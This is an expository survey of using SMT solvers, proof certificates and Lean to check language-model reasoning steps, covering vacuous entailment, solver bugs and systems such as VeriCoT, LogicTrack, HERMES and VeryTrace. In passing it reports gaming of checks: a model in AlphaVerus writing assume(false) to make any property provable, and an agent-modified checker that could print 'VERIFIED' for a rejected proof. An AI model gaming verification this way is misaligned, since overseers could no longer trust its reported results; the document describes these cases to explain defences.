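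Under SMT-LIB, a core lists only the statements the user labelled, so an unlabelled premise can be essential to the result without appearing in the core. The core also isn't always minimal. According to cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, solvers generally try to shrink it, but they don't run further queries to do so. A user who needs a minimal core can remove one premise at a time and test the rest again.

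There can be more than one minimal core. If we add the premise that the lamp is sold out, so she cannot buy it, that premise alone refutes the claim that she buys the lamp. The three premises about money together also refute it, and the solver may return either set. A core therefore shows one way the conclusion follows, which may differ from the argument in the written step.

### When the premises conflict

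If the premises contradict each other, for example by stating both that 40 dollars remain and that 50 dollars remain, they entail every claim. This problem is known as vacuous entailment. A checker that tests only the premises together with the negated claim will get `unsat` for every step and accept it, because adding a statement cannot remove the contradiction. Checkers usually add each accepted claim to the premises of the next step, so once a contradiction enters the premises, every later step passes.

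If the premises are inconsistent, the solver returns `unsat` whether the claim or its negation is added, so running both queries detects the problem. A single query on the premises alone also detects it, and a checker can run that query before looking at any claim. An unsat core is not a safe substitute. If a complete core omits the negated claim, the premises must be inconsistent, but because a core need not be minimal or unique, the solver may include the negated claim even when the premises conflict without it.

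An AI system can exploit vacuous entailment. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes AlphaVerus, a system that generates programs and proofs that they are correct. Its model learned to write `assume(false)`, which adds a false premise from which any property of the program follows. Philipp also warns that one of his own theorems, about translating programs into solver queries, is vacuous if certain axioms are inconsistent.

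Neither query detects a false premise, such as a misread price, unless it conflicts with another premise.

### Questions that solvers cannot settle

A SAT solver with enough time and memory always reaches an answer, because a formula with finitely many variables has finitely many assignments. The same guarantee holds for linear arithmetic, in which unknowns can be added and multiplied by fixed numbers. The price of n chairs at 20 dollars each is linear, but the price of n chairs at p dollars each is nonlinear when both n and p are unknown. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Solvers can still settle many nonlinear problems in whole numbers.

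Statements about "all" or "some" objects are also hard for solvers. A solver normally handles a statement about all x by picking particular values for x, often by looking for expressions in the problem that match a pattern. In *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions*, Lv, Dong and colleagues give a small example where this often fails. The premises are that f(2x) = 2x and g(2x) = 2x for every real number x, and the question is whether f and g are always equal. They are, since any real number c is twice c/2. But nothing in the problem has the form c/2, so solvers often search until they run out of time.

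Lv and colleagues used a language model to suggest definitions for the unknown functions, such as f(x) = x, which a solver then tested. On a benchmark of 1,481 problems, Z3 solved 80.0% more with this method than without it, and cvc5 solved 183.6% more. The gains were largest on satisfiable problems, because one suggestion that works shows that the problem is satisfiable, while one that fails rules out only itself. When used to check reasoning steps, the method should therefore be better at finding counterexamples than at confirming that a step follows.

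A solver can time out even where an answer must exist. Janota and Jakubův ran five solver configurations on 1,753 benchmark problems in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. With a 30-second limit, all five failed on 82 of them. With a 20-minute limit, all five failed on eight of 519 problems from the 2026 solver competition. These benchmarks are far harder than a shopping sum or a typical step in a chain of thought, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a step checker would time out. Timeouts can also be erratic. Philipp cites earlier work in which changing a query without altering its meaning changed the solver's response.

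A checker should keep `unknown` apart from `sat`, because only `sat` comes with a counterexample to inspect.

### Wrong answers

Solvers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. Researchers look for these errors by fuzzing, which means generating many formulas, often by altering existing ones, and comparing a solver's answers with those of other solvers. The most important errors here are soundness bugs, in which a solver returns `sat` for an unsatisfiable formula or `unsat` for a satisfiable one.

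*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reported that a tool called STORM found 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers, all of which the developers confirmed. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, with OpFuzz, a tool that only swaps operators, for example "less than" for "greater than". The solvers' developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. More than half of the 819 appeared in the solvers' default modes, so ordinary users could have encountered them.

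Later searches still found errors, but fewer. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, including formulas for recently added features. It reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, of which developers confirmed 43. Thirty-five of the 45 were crashes, which cannot mislead anyone about a step. Six were invalid models, where the solver correctly reported that a formula was satisfiable but returned a model that did not satisfy it, and four were soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years. The smaller total does not show that solvers have become safer, since the studies used different methods and amounts of testing.

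Many of the formulas that trigger these bugs are unusual. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes one in Z3 that mixes whole-number arithmetic with the cosine function. But Philipp found one in Z3's default configuration that a person can check by hand. The formula requires that a set B contain 0, that all its members be among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the union of B with itself have four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, yet Z3 returned `unsat`.

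In a test by refutation, a wrong `unsat` is the dangerous error because it makes the checker accept a step that does not follow. A wrong `sat` is easier to catch because the solver has to supply a model, which anyone can check by substituting its values into the formula.

### Certificates

To make `unsat` equally easy to check, a solver can write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can verify. Clause learning produces most of this record along the way. For the four clauses about the lamp and the rug, a complete certificate in the LRAT format has two lines:

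```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The top line adds clause 5. The number 1 after it stands for x, a zero ends the clause, and the hint "1 2" lists the clauses that justify it. To check the line, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The bottom line adds clause 6, which is empty, and the checker reaches a conflict by applying the clauses in its hint, 5, 3 and 4. An empty clause can never be true, so deriving one proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

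The older DRAT format has no such hints, so the checker must search for the relevant clauses. LRAT files are easier to check, and a checker without a search procedure is small enough for people to prove it correct. Both formats also allow steps that add a clause that does not follow from the others but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Philipp leaves these steps out of his certificates for SMT solvers because they are unsound when combined with theories such as arithmetic.

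An SMT certificate must also justify what the theory solver did. For the lamp, it must show that 45 ≤ `lamp`, `lamp` ≤ `left` and `left` ≤ 40 cannot all be true. The certificate can list a multiplier for each inequality, to be applied before adding them up. Here every multiplier is 1, both unknowns cancel, and the sum is 45 ≤ 40, which is false. Checking the multipliers takes only a few additions, even if finding them took a long search.

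There is no single format for such records. SMT-LIB has a command for requesting a proof but leaves the format to each solver. SMTInterpol, for example, uses its own format, *RESOLUTE*. In *Alethe* (2021), the veriT developers proposed their solver's format as a basis for a shared one. As *PICID* (2025) explains, an Alethe proof starts from assumptions taken from the problem, applies a named rule at each step and ends with the empty clause. One rule, for instance, derives "A or C" from "if A then B, otherwise C". The program Carcara can check these proofs, though nobody has formally verified Carcara itself. Isabelle can also rebuild them as proofs for its own kernel.

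Certificates help only if the checker works. Philipp compared existing checkers with new, formally verified ones and found that three existing checkers accepted false proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One of them, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. As a result, it wrongly found a contradiction in a formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false.

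A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. SMT-LIB scripts can make assertions in a temporary scope and later discard them, but a new solver called Sundance ignored the scope commands. When a script asserted x = 1 in a temporary scope, discarded it and then asserted x = 2, Sundance returned `unsat` with a correct proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof. This error could do real harm in a reasoning-step checker that tests each claim in a temporary scope, because discarded claims would remain among the premises of later steps. Philipp concludes that the checker must itself read the original problem and confirm that the certificate starts from the statements in force.

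### Solvers and checkers written by AI

Certificates become more important when no human has written the solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code write all the code for an SMT solver. The solver handles statements about equality and unspecified functions, such as the cvc5 exercises about f. The agent's first version ignored "and", "or" and "not", and a later one sometimes returned `unsat` for satisfiable formulas. The researchers had the agent write a fuzzer and compare its solver with an established one, which exposed many of the errors. In the final comparison, with three minutes allowed per problem, the new solver solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5.

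The agent could also improve the search. In one family of problems, a chain of statements makes each variable equal to the next by one of two routes, and a final statement denies that the first and last variables are equal. People see immediately that both routes give x₁ = x₂, but the formula doesn't contain that equation, so a standard solver tries every combination of routes, and the number of combinations doubles with each link. When asked to avoid this, the agent wrote a step that extracts what both routes have in common before the search begins. The solver then settled these problems instantly.

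Proofs were much harder. For each unsatisfiable problem, the solver was supposed to write a Lean file that states the problem's assumptions as axioms and derives `False` from them. Lean tactics called `grind` and `bv_decide` fill in the theory lemmas and the true-or-false reasoning. Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 such files, about 7%. `grind` failed in 2,244 cases, and most of the other failures were timeouts. Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs, so the failures do not show that the solver's answers were wrong, but 93% of these answers have no accepted proof. Even the accepted files depend on more than Lean's kernel, because `bv_decide` also relies on Lean's compiler, as Philipp notes.

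AI agents also wrote primo, Janota and Jakubův's successor to this solver. After tuning, it solved more problems in linear real arithmetic than the winner of that category in the 2026 competition. The researchers relied on fuzzing to find errors and admit that it was sometimes not enough. Agents have become good at making solvers fast, but speed is not evidence that a solver's answers are correct.

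Philipp's agents kept Z3 and added certificates to it. They wrote two checkers for these certificates, one in Isabelle and one in the programming language Rust, each with a proof that it never accepts a certificate for a satisfiable problem. The test problems were 3,726 queries that a verification tool produced while checking 20 programs. The two checkers certified 3,710 of them, and another verified checker handled the remaining 16, which involved operations on individual bits. The whole process took about as long as the original verification.

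This success rate applies to a narrow range of problems. The 20 programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, and the agents had designed the certificate format around them. The format does not cover queries about text strings, for example, so the checkers report these as not certified. In a later test of the system's defences, a modified checker still passed verification but could print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected, because verification did not cover the code that prints the result. Philipp froze that code so that the agents could no longer change it unnoticed.

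## Translating each written step into logic and checking it

Solvers need formulas, but language models do most of their reasoning in prose. Some researchers would leave it in prose and have other programs translate each step into logic. Prose lets a model try out an idea before making it precise, and it suits subjects such as law and medicine, which have no formal library like Lean's. A single step is also usually much easier to prove than a whole problem. *VeriCoT* says that translation also makes unstated premises explicit, so readers only have to decide whether to accept them.

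### Solving the problem without the model's steps

Some systems from 2023 used solvers more simply, by giving them the whole problem. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into understanding the question, planning a solution and carrying it out, and uses the language model only for the first part. The model writes the conditions in the question as formulas, and the solver Z3 finds the answer. On school word problems that involve systems of equations, SatLM answered 69.4% correctly, compared with 46.5% for the same model writing an ordinary chain of thought. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a different solver for each of four types of problem, and passes the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can repair its formulas.

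Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, had a model translate each problem ten times, ran Prover9 on every translation and took the most common answer. With GPT-4, this method scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles about facts and rules. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, it scored 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4's ordinary chain of thought, a difference small enough to be chance.

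In all of these systems, the solver derives the answer itself and doesn't check an argument that a model has written. It can print a proof, as Ye and colleagues point out, but that proof records the solver's own reasoning. Given the lamp problem, Z3 would correctly report that the buyer cannot have the lamp. It would report the same thing if a model had already written that three chairs cost 70 dollars, because the model's steps are not part of the query.

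Olausson and colleagues also describe a difficulty for any step-by-step checker. One problem's premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain

VeriCoT, from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services, takes a finished chain of thought and works through it in order. It keeps a list of premises and a longer list of established statements, which contains those premises and the earlier steps. Each new step goes through up to five stages:

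1. **Translation.** A language model writes the step in SMT-LIB, using the vocabulary of the earlier steps. If that vocabulary is too small, a second prompt adds to it, for example with a function for a person's age in a given year. After three failed rounds, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
2. **Contradiction.** Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the step's negation. If they do, VeriCoT reports a contradiction and leaves the step off the list.
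3. **Entailment.** If the established statements entail the step, it passes.
4. **Missing premises.** If they leave it open, a language model proposes supporting premises from the question, an attached document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with the established statements, and tests entailment again. A step that still does not follow is "ungrounded".
5. **Judging the premises.** A model judge decides whether the document supports each premise taken from it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. This stage is optional.

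An ungrounded step makes the whole chain fail, but VeriCoT still adds it to the established statements, so one gap does not automatically make every later step fail. Running the solver's contradiction test before its entailment test also gives some protection against vacuous entailment, because the contradiction test would flag the next step if the established statements conflicted with one another.

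In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to the attached document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
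| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

The third step is narrower than the rule in the document but follows from it, because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The last step follows from the first three.

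The *VeriCoT* preprint of November 2025 then considers a faulty second step, that Charlie is at most 15, and states that the common-sense premise contradicts it. This is a mistake, and the version presented at ICLR 2026 repeats it. The premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. An age of 14 satisfies both the premise and the faulty step, so Z3 would find them satisfiable together, and by VeriCoT's definitions the step is ungrounded. A contradiction would also need a lower limit, such as a rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. Charlie would then be at least 17.

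VeriCoT should reject the faulty step under either label, but the label determines how. A contradicted step fails at once. An open step goes on to the fourth stage, where a language model looks for premises that would support it. For "Charlie is at most 15", the model might propose "Charlie has not yet turned 16". That premise is false, but it is consistent with everything established so far and entails the step, so the solver would accept it. Only the model judge could then stop the step from passing.

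### What passing the check predicts

VeriCoT was tested on chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three datasets: ProofWriter; BioASQ, which pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts; and SARA, which tests the application of US tax law. Precision here means the share of passing chains that have the right answer.

| Dataset | Pass rate without generated premises | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy of all chains | Accuracy of failing chains |
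|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The last column can be calculated from the three before it. On ProofWriter, passing is a useful sign, since chains that pass have the right answer 94% of the time and chains that fail have it 61% of the time. On BioASQ the gap is only about four points, so the verdict is little help in deciding whether to believe a biomedical answer. Most failing chains on all three datasets had the right answer. Some of them surely contained bad reasoning, and in others VeriCoT probably mistranslated a good step or failed to find its premises. These figures can't distinguish the two cases because they measure only whether the answers are right.

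Nearly all of the chains that passed needed generated premises. Without them, at most one chain in thirty passed. The quality of these premises is therefore crucial, and the evidence on it comes from a model judge. Depending on the dataset, the judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the source as supported by it, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. It rated only 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises as necessary.

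Such verdicts may be unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested model judges by inserting errors into the steps of mathematical solutions, and the judges' acceptance rates barely changed. The judges seemed to respond mostly to whether the chain agreed with its final answer. Comparing one premise with one document is easier than auditing a long solution, so VeriCoT's judge may well do better, but human labels would be more convincing.

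VeriCoT can also return the errors it finds to the model and ask for a revised chain. This raised the pass rate to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The feedback mostly produced chains that were easier to verify. Adding the model judge's comments made little difference, and the pass rate on SARA was slightly lower with them.

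### Checking while the model is still writing

A check on a finished chain comes late if an early error has already spread through the rest. Hu and colleagues therefore designed LogicTrack to check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to divide a step into the facts it uses, the background assumptions it relies on and one new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into SMT-LIB, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. LogicTrack then computes a reward:

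reward = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × validity

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. The grounding score is 1 if the facts come from the problem's premises and not from the claim in question, any added common sense is acceptable, and the premises are jointly satisfiable. Otherwise it is 0. The validity score is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises contradict it or GPT-4o-mini never produces a well-formed translation. An undecided step gets a fixed score in between. The published definition has no separate score for a step that the premises neither prove nor contradict, so "Charlie is at most 15" would apparently get partial credit too.

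LogicTrack accepts a step if its reward is at least 0.8 and the average reward for the chain so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise it backtracks: it discards the step, adds the reason for the failure to the model's input and has the model continue from the last accepted step. For instance, if the model wrote that the buyer can afford the lamp, the feedback would be that the premises contradict this, and the model would try again from the step stating that 40 dollars remain. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack accepts the candidate with the highest reward. This keeps the chain from getting stuck, but it means a finished chain can contain steps that never met the thresholds.

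Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks. In one of the largest changes, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of unverified steps on FOLIO fell from 75.63% to 27.79%, but its accuracy did not improve, slipping from 79.31% to 77.59%. The accuracy figures match a test set of 116 questions, in which case the model got only two fewer right.

The fall in unverified steps is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the measurement uses the same kind of check as the search. LogicTrack keeps retrying steps that its translator and solver reject, and then reports how many steps they accept. If a check passed half of all steps at random, retrying each failed step once would raise the share that pass from 50% to 75% without improving any of the reasoning. A model might also learn from the feedback to write steps that are easier for GPT-4o-mini to translate. Retrying does not guarantee a fall,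 though, since Gemini's share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks, including SARA, where it went from 55.04% to 68.36%.

Accuracy is better evidence because the answer key does not depend on the checker. Average accuracy over the eight benchmarks rose for all seven models, from 0.2 points for Gemini to 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini. But accuracy does not closely track the share of verified steps. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions about short passages, GPT-4o-mini's unverified share fell from 46.26% to 16.05% while its accuracy dropped from 61.93% to 54.55%.

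An experiment on SARA supports the same conclusion. When Hu and colleagues used only the grounding score, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 10.7 points, even though its share of unverified steps rose from 32.55% to 37.19%. With the full reward, accuracy rose by 12.9 points and the unverified share fell to 10.81%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore did not require more steps to pass the solver. To find out whether the steps improved, researchers could have people label the finished chains or recheck them with a different translator. They would also need a comparison in which the model retries equally often at random.

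*Sequent-Prover* (2026) uses a model that writes SMT-LIB itself, without a separate translator, and sends it to Z3 in the middle of its reasoning. The models that Chen and colleagues trained similarly write their own formal summaries. Because a model could send Z3 only trivial queries, every reasoning record in the training data must include at least one substantial query that is based on the problem and gets a real answer.

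### Turning mathematical steps into Lean statements

Mathematics often goes beyond what an SMT solver can settle, so some systems translate each step into a small Lean theorem. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give the example of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. A model concludes that the original price was $36, and the translator, GPT-4o, produces a statement like this one:

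```
theorem test (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) : original = 36 := by sorry
```

The two hypotheses contain what the step relies on, and the claim after the colon is the step's result. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then has up to 16 attempts to replace `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts.

Safe gives every step one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. It does not try to prove a step's negation, so the last label covers false steps, true steps that the prover could not prove, and mistranslations of true steps. In a sample of 43,652 steps, GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 (71%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from chains with a correct answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed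 to prove. This difference is far too small to justify rejecting a chain because of one unproved step.

Liu and colleagues therefore train a very small neural network to estimate from the sequence of labels whether the answer is right, rather than rejecting chains outright. Safe combines that estimate with the score from a process reward model and picks the best of five solutions. On MATH-500, a set of secondary-school competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.1% with a single solution to 60.0%. Most of the improvement came from having five solutions and a learned scorer, since the best process reward model reached 58.1% by itself. Across four models, adding the Lean labels raised accuracy on this benchmark by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The label network alone did worse than the best reward model on all four, even though Lean had checked a proof for every "proved" label.

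*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) moved the Lean check into the reasoning process, as LogicTrack did with Z3. The model can pause to submit a step to a tool, and is instructed to do so for every critical step. One model translates the step into Lean. The Lean statement is then translated back into English and compared with the original to catch some mistranslations. A second model tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel, with four attempts. HERMES stores the steps it has proved and supplies the three most relevant as hypotheses for the next check.

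The tool returns "correct", "incorrect" or "verification failure". It can return "incorrect" because HERMES, unlike Safe, looks for a disproof. A Lean statement of this kind covers all values of its variables, so one counterexample refutes it. If HERMES negates the whole statement, as its mention of counterexamples suggests, an age of 17 would refute "anyone aged at most 18 is at most 15". HERMES would then report Charlie's faulty step as incorrect, where VeriCoT should report it as ungrounded. It would also report a good step as incorrect if the translator had left out a hypothesis that the step needs.

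HERMES improved accuracy most on hard problems. The figures below are for DeepSeek-V3.2 with one attempt per problem. The middle column gives the result of using Safe, with HERMES's translator and prover, to choose among five solutions.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Updated Safe, best of five | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.8% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
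| CollegeMath | 79.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| HARDMath2 | 25.6% | 30.3% | 33.6% |

HERMES also used about a quarter to a sixth as many reasoning tokens as the methods that generate five solutions. The AIME figures come from 30 competition problems and vary from run to run. For example, in single runs, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.3% without HERMES and 86.7% with it, but it averaged 71.3% over five runs without HERMES, so the single-run comparison probably overstates the gain.

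The benefit depends on how often the prover can prove or disprove a step. When Ospanov and colleagues removed the proving model and left only Lean's built-in solvers, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 50.0% on AIME, about the same as its average of 48.0% with no checking. With the proving model, it scored 66.7%. More attempts also raised accuracy on HARDMath2, from 15.6% with one attempt each at translation and proof to 30.3% with four of each and 33.7% with eight translations and 16 proof attempts.

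After a verification failure, HERMES leaves the model to decide what to do. The model can proceed with caution and check the step by its own reasoning, so an unresolved step can still support the final answer. Such steps are fairly common, as the prover found proofs for 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. When people inspected a sample of the translations, they judged 86% accurate on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME.

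Geometry is overrepresented among the failures, accounting for 16 of 50 unresolved steps from MATH-500 but only one of 50 correctly translated ones. Lean's main library has more than 56,000 entries for algebra but only about 5,800 for geometry, so both the translator and the prover have much less to draw on in geometry. A correct geometry step is therefore more likely to fail verification than a correct algebra step.

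## Executing what can be executed and having a model judge the rest

HERMES leaves the steps it cannot settle to the model that wrote them. Other systems are designed to handle such steps. A program checks everything it can run, and a model judge assesses the rest.

The main argument for this split is that much reasoning has no usable formal version. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formal libraries lack much of what research mathematics needs, and that formalizing a research result can take months or years. Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem weakens that argument for mathematics, but ordinary language is harder to formalize. Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERGE* that a statement like "the painting is beautiful" has no definite truth value, and that any formula for it would need fragile,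 invented definitions.

Leaving everything to a judge has its own problems. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked ChatGPT whether whole chains of reasoning were correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it gave the right verdict on 98% of the valid chains but only 4% of the faulty ones, because it called nearly everything correct. Today's judges are much better, but *SymStep* (2026) objects that a model judging its own reasoning can miss its own errors, and this objection applies however strong the model is.

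Systems divide the work between code execution and a judging model in different ways. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lets a judging model pause up to three times to run Python when a step needs a calculation. *SCI-PRM* (2026) first runs the code in a reasoning chain, then has a judge assess whether the model chose a suitable tool and used its output correctly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends exact comparison for dates, identifiers and numbers.

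### Steps that name their premises

Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the judge. In their format, Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in the question and then its own steps, and lists with each step the numbers of the statements it uses. The judge receives only the step and those statements.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adds such lists of premises to finished chains. A step's premises must be sufficient to verify it, and removing any one of them must make the step unverifiable. Judging each step on its premises alone improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

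The lists also help trace the effects of a mistake. In the chain with the 70-dollar chairs, the step that 30 dollars remain is valid but rests on a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. Once a judge has found the original mistake, a program can find the steps that depend on it by following the links.

Declared premises can help even if no program checks anything. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then judge each module separately. They tested this on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proof whole. In both cases, about three-quarters of its objections were right. The test set is very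 small, and the method lacks the guarantee of a formal proof.

### How VeryTrace checks a chain

VeryTrace, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Boğaziçi University, combines declared premises with a program that runs calculations. First, a model lists the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints. Some constraints must hold after every step, and others only at the end. The model reads only the problem, not the chain of thought, because it might otherwise leave out a condition that the chain breaks.

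A second model then translates the chain into typed steps. An "assume" step takes something from the problem's context, a "compute" step contains a formula and its claimed result, a "deduce" step draws an inference, and a "conclude" step gives the answer. For the same chain, facts 1, 2 and 3 might be the buyer's budget, the three chairs with their price, and the price of the lamp. The translation would look roughly like this:

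| Step | Type | Premises | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute | fact 2 | cost = 3 × 20, result 70 |
| 2 | compute | fact 1, step 1 | left = 100 − cost, result 30 |
| 3 | deduce | fact 3, step 2 | The lamp costs more than she has left |
| 4 | conclude | step 3 | She does not buy the lamp |

The verifier carries out these checks:

- **References.** A program confirms that each step has the required fields and cites only facts and earlier steps.
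- **Constraints.** A program evaluates constraints that have an executable form, such as `left >= 0`, and a judge assesses the others.
- **Calculations.** A program evaluates each formula and compares the result with the claimed one. Here it would get 60 for step 1 and report the 70 as an error.
- **Deductions and assumptions.** A judge decides whether each deduction follows from its premises by the rule it names, and whether each assumption is consistent with the problem.
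- **Conclusion.** A judge takes all the earlier claims as valid and decides whether the answer follows from them.

If any check fails, VeryTrace sends the step number and the reason to the original model, which revises its reasoning. This can happen up to five times.

The reference check catches any step that cites a later one. This also rules out circular arguments, since a circle of citations must include one to a later step. But the check doesn't test whether a step needs the premises it cites. If step 3 also cited the shop's opening hours, the program would accept the citation. The inference would still be valid, but the citation would misrepresent what the step depends on, and an error in the opening hours would seem to affect the conclusion about the lamp. An SMT solver could use an unsatisfiable core to show that the premise is unnecessary, but only if someone had translated the step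 into logic.

Models probably often cite premises that a step doesn't need. When Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o name the premises of steps in competition mathematics, about 31% of those it named were not in the reference annotations. It also missed about 10% of the annotated premises. A missing premise is more serious, because the judge must either reject a good step or fill in the premise on its own.

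The calculation check has a similar limit. If the translator wrote `left = 100 - 2 * 20` with the result 60, the program would confirm the arithmetic even though the buyer wants three chairs. The chain can also affect the context, because the prompts published with *VeryTrace* instruct the second model to add any assumptions and constraints it finds in the reasoning. A chain could therefore introduce a ten-dollar voucher that the problem never mentions. The voucher would be consistent with everything in the problem and would make the lamp affordable.

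### How much the program contributes

VeryTrace's clearest results come from runs in which one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, did everything from writing the chains to judging them. The tests were the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 300 tasks of planning a robot's route through a grid, and CLUTRR, which asks how people in a short story are related. The table also includes Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft.

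| Task | Chain of thought | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.33% | 86.67% | 90.00% |
| Grid planning | 60.33% | 70.00% | 89.33% |
| CLUTRR | 36.00% | 70.33% | 70.00% |

The AIME gain is two problems, which could easily be chance. The planning gain is far too large to be chance, though some of it may come from allowing up to five revisions.

To find out what the program contributed, the researchers replaced the mechanical checks on constraints and calculations with model judges. The AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. On grid planning, the all-judge version did slightly better than the full system on small grids (99% against 98%) but worse on medium (84% against 91%) and large ones (77% against 82%). It averaged 86.7%, compared with 90.3% for the full system in this experiment and 60.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. Most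 of the planning gain therefore remained without mechanical checks on constraints or calculations, so it must come from the structured format, the judges' feedback or the extra attempts.

The program's share of the work varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Constraint checks done by program | Calculation checks done by program |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| Grid planning, small | 43.3% | 62.3% |
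| Grid planning, medium | 40.8% | 66.0% |
| Grid planning, large | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| CLUTRR | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Even on AIME, the program checked less of the reasoning than the 80.7% figure suggests, because that figure covers only calculations. A judge checked every deduction and assumption. On CLUTRR, judges did almost all the checking, which is consistent with VeryTrace doing no better there than Chain-of-Verification.

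The researchers also tested the verifier alone on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common errors are. If one solution in ten were faulty, only about 1% of the accepted solutions would contain an error, but slightly more than half of the rejected ones would be correct. VeryTrace would then often send correct reasoning to a model for repair. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the verifier's error rates may be higher on harder material.

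### Routing claims to a solver or to judges

VERGE, which Singh and colleagues developed largely at Amazon Web Services, checks the claims in a model's answer instead of the steps that led to it. It splits the answer into small claims and has a model classify each one. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the Z3 solver. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of five model judges, as do claims that cause a solver error or timeout. On 54 test claims, including traps such as "The team gave 110% effort", the classifier was right 94% of the time.

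Before Z3 checks a claim, VERGE makes three translations of it and tests whether they agree. For each pair, it uses Z3 to search for a case where one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the two are equivalent. For example, `spent <= 100` is equivalent to `not (spent > 100)`, but not to `spent < 100`, because the two differ when `spent` is exactly 100. At least two of the three translations must be equivalent. This filters out occasional translation errors, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

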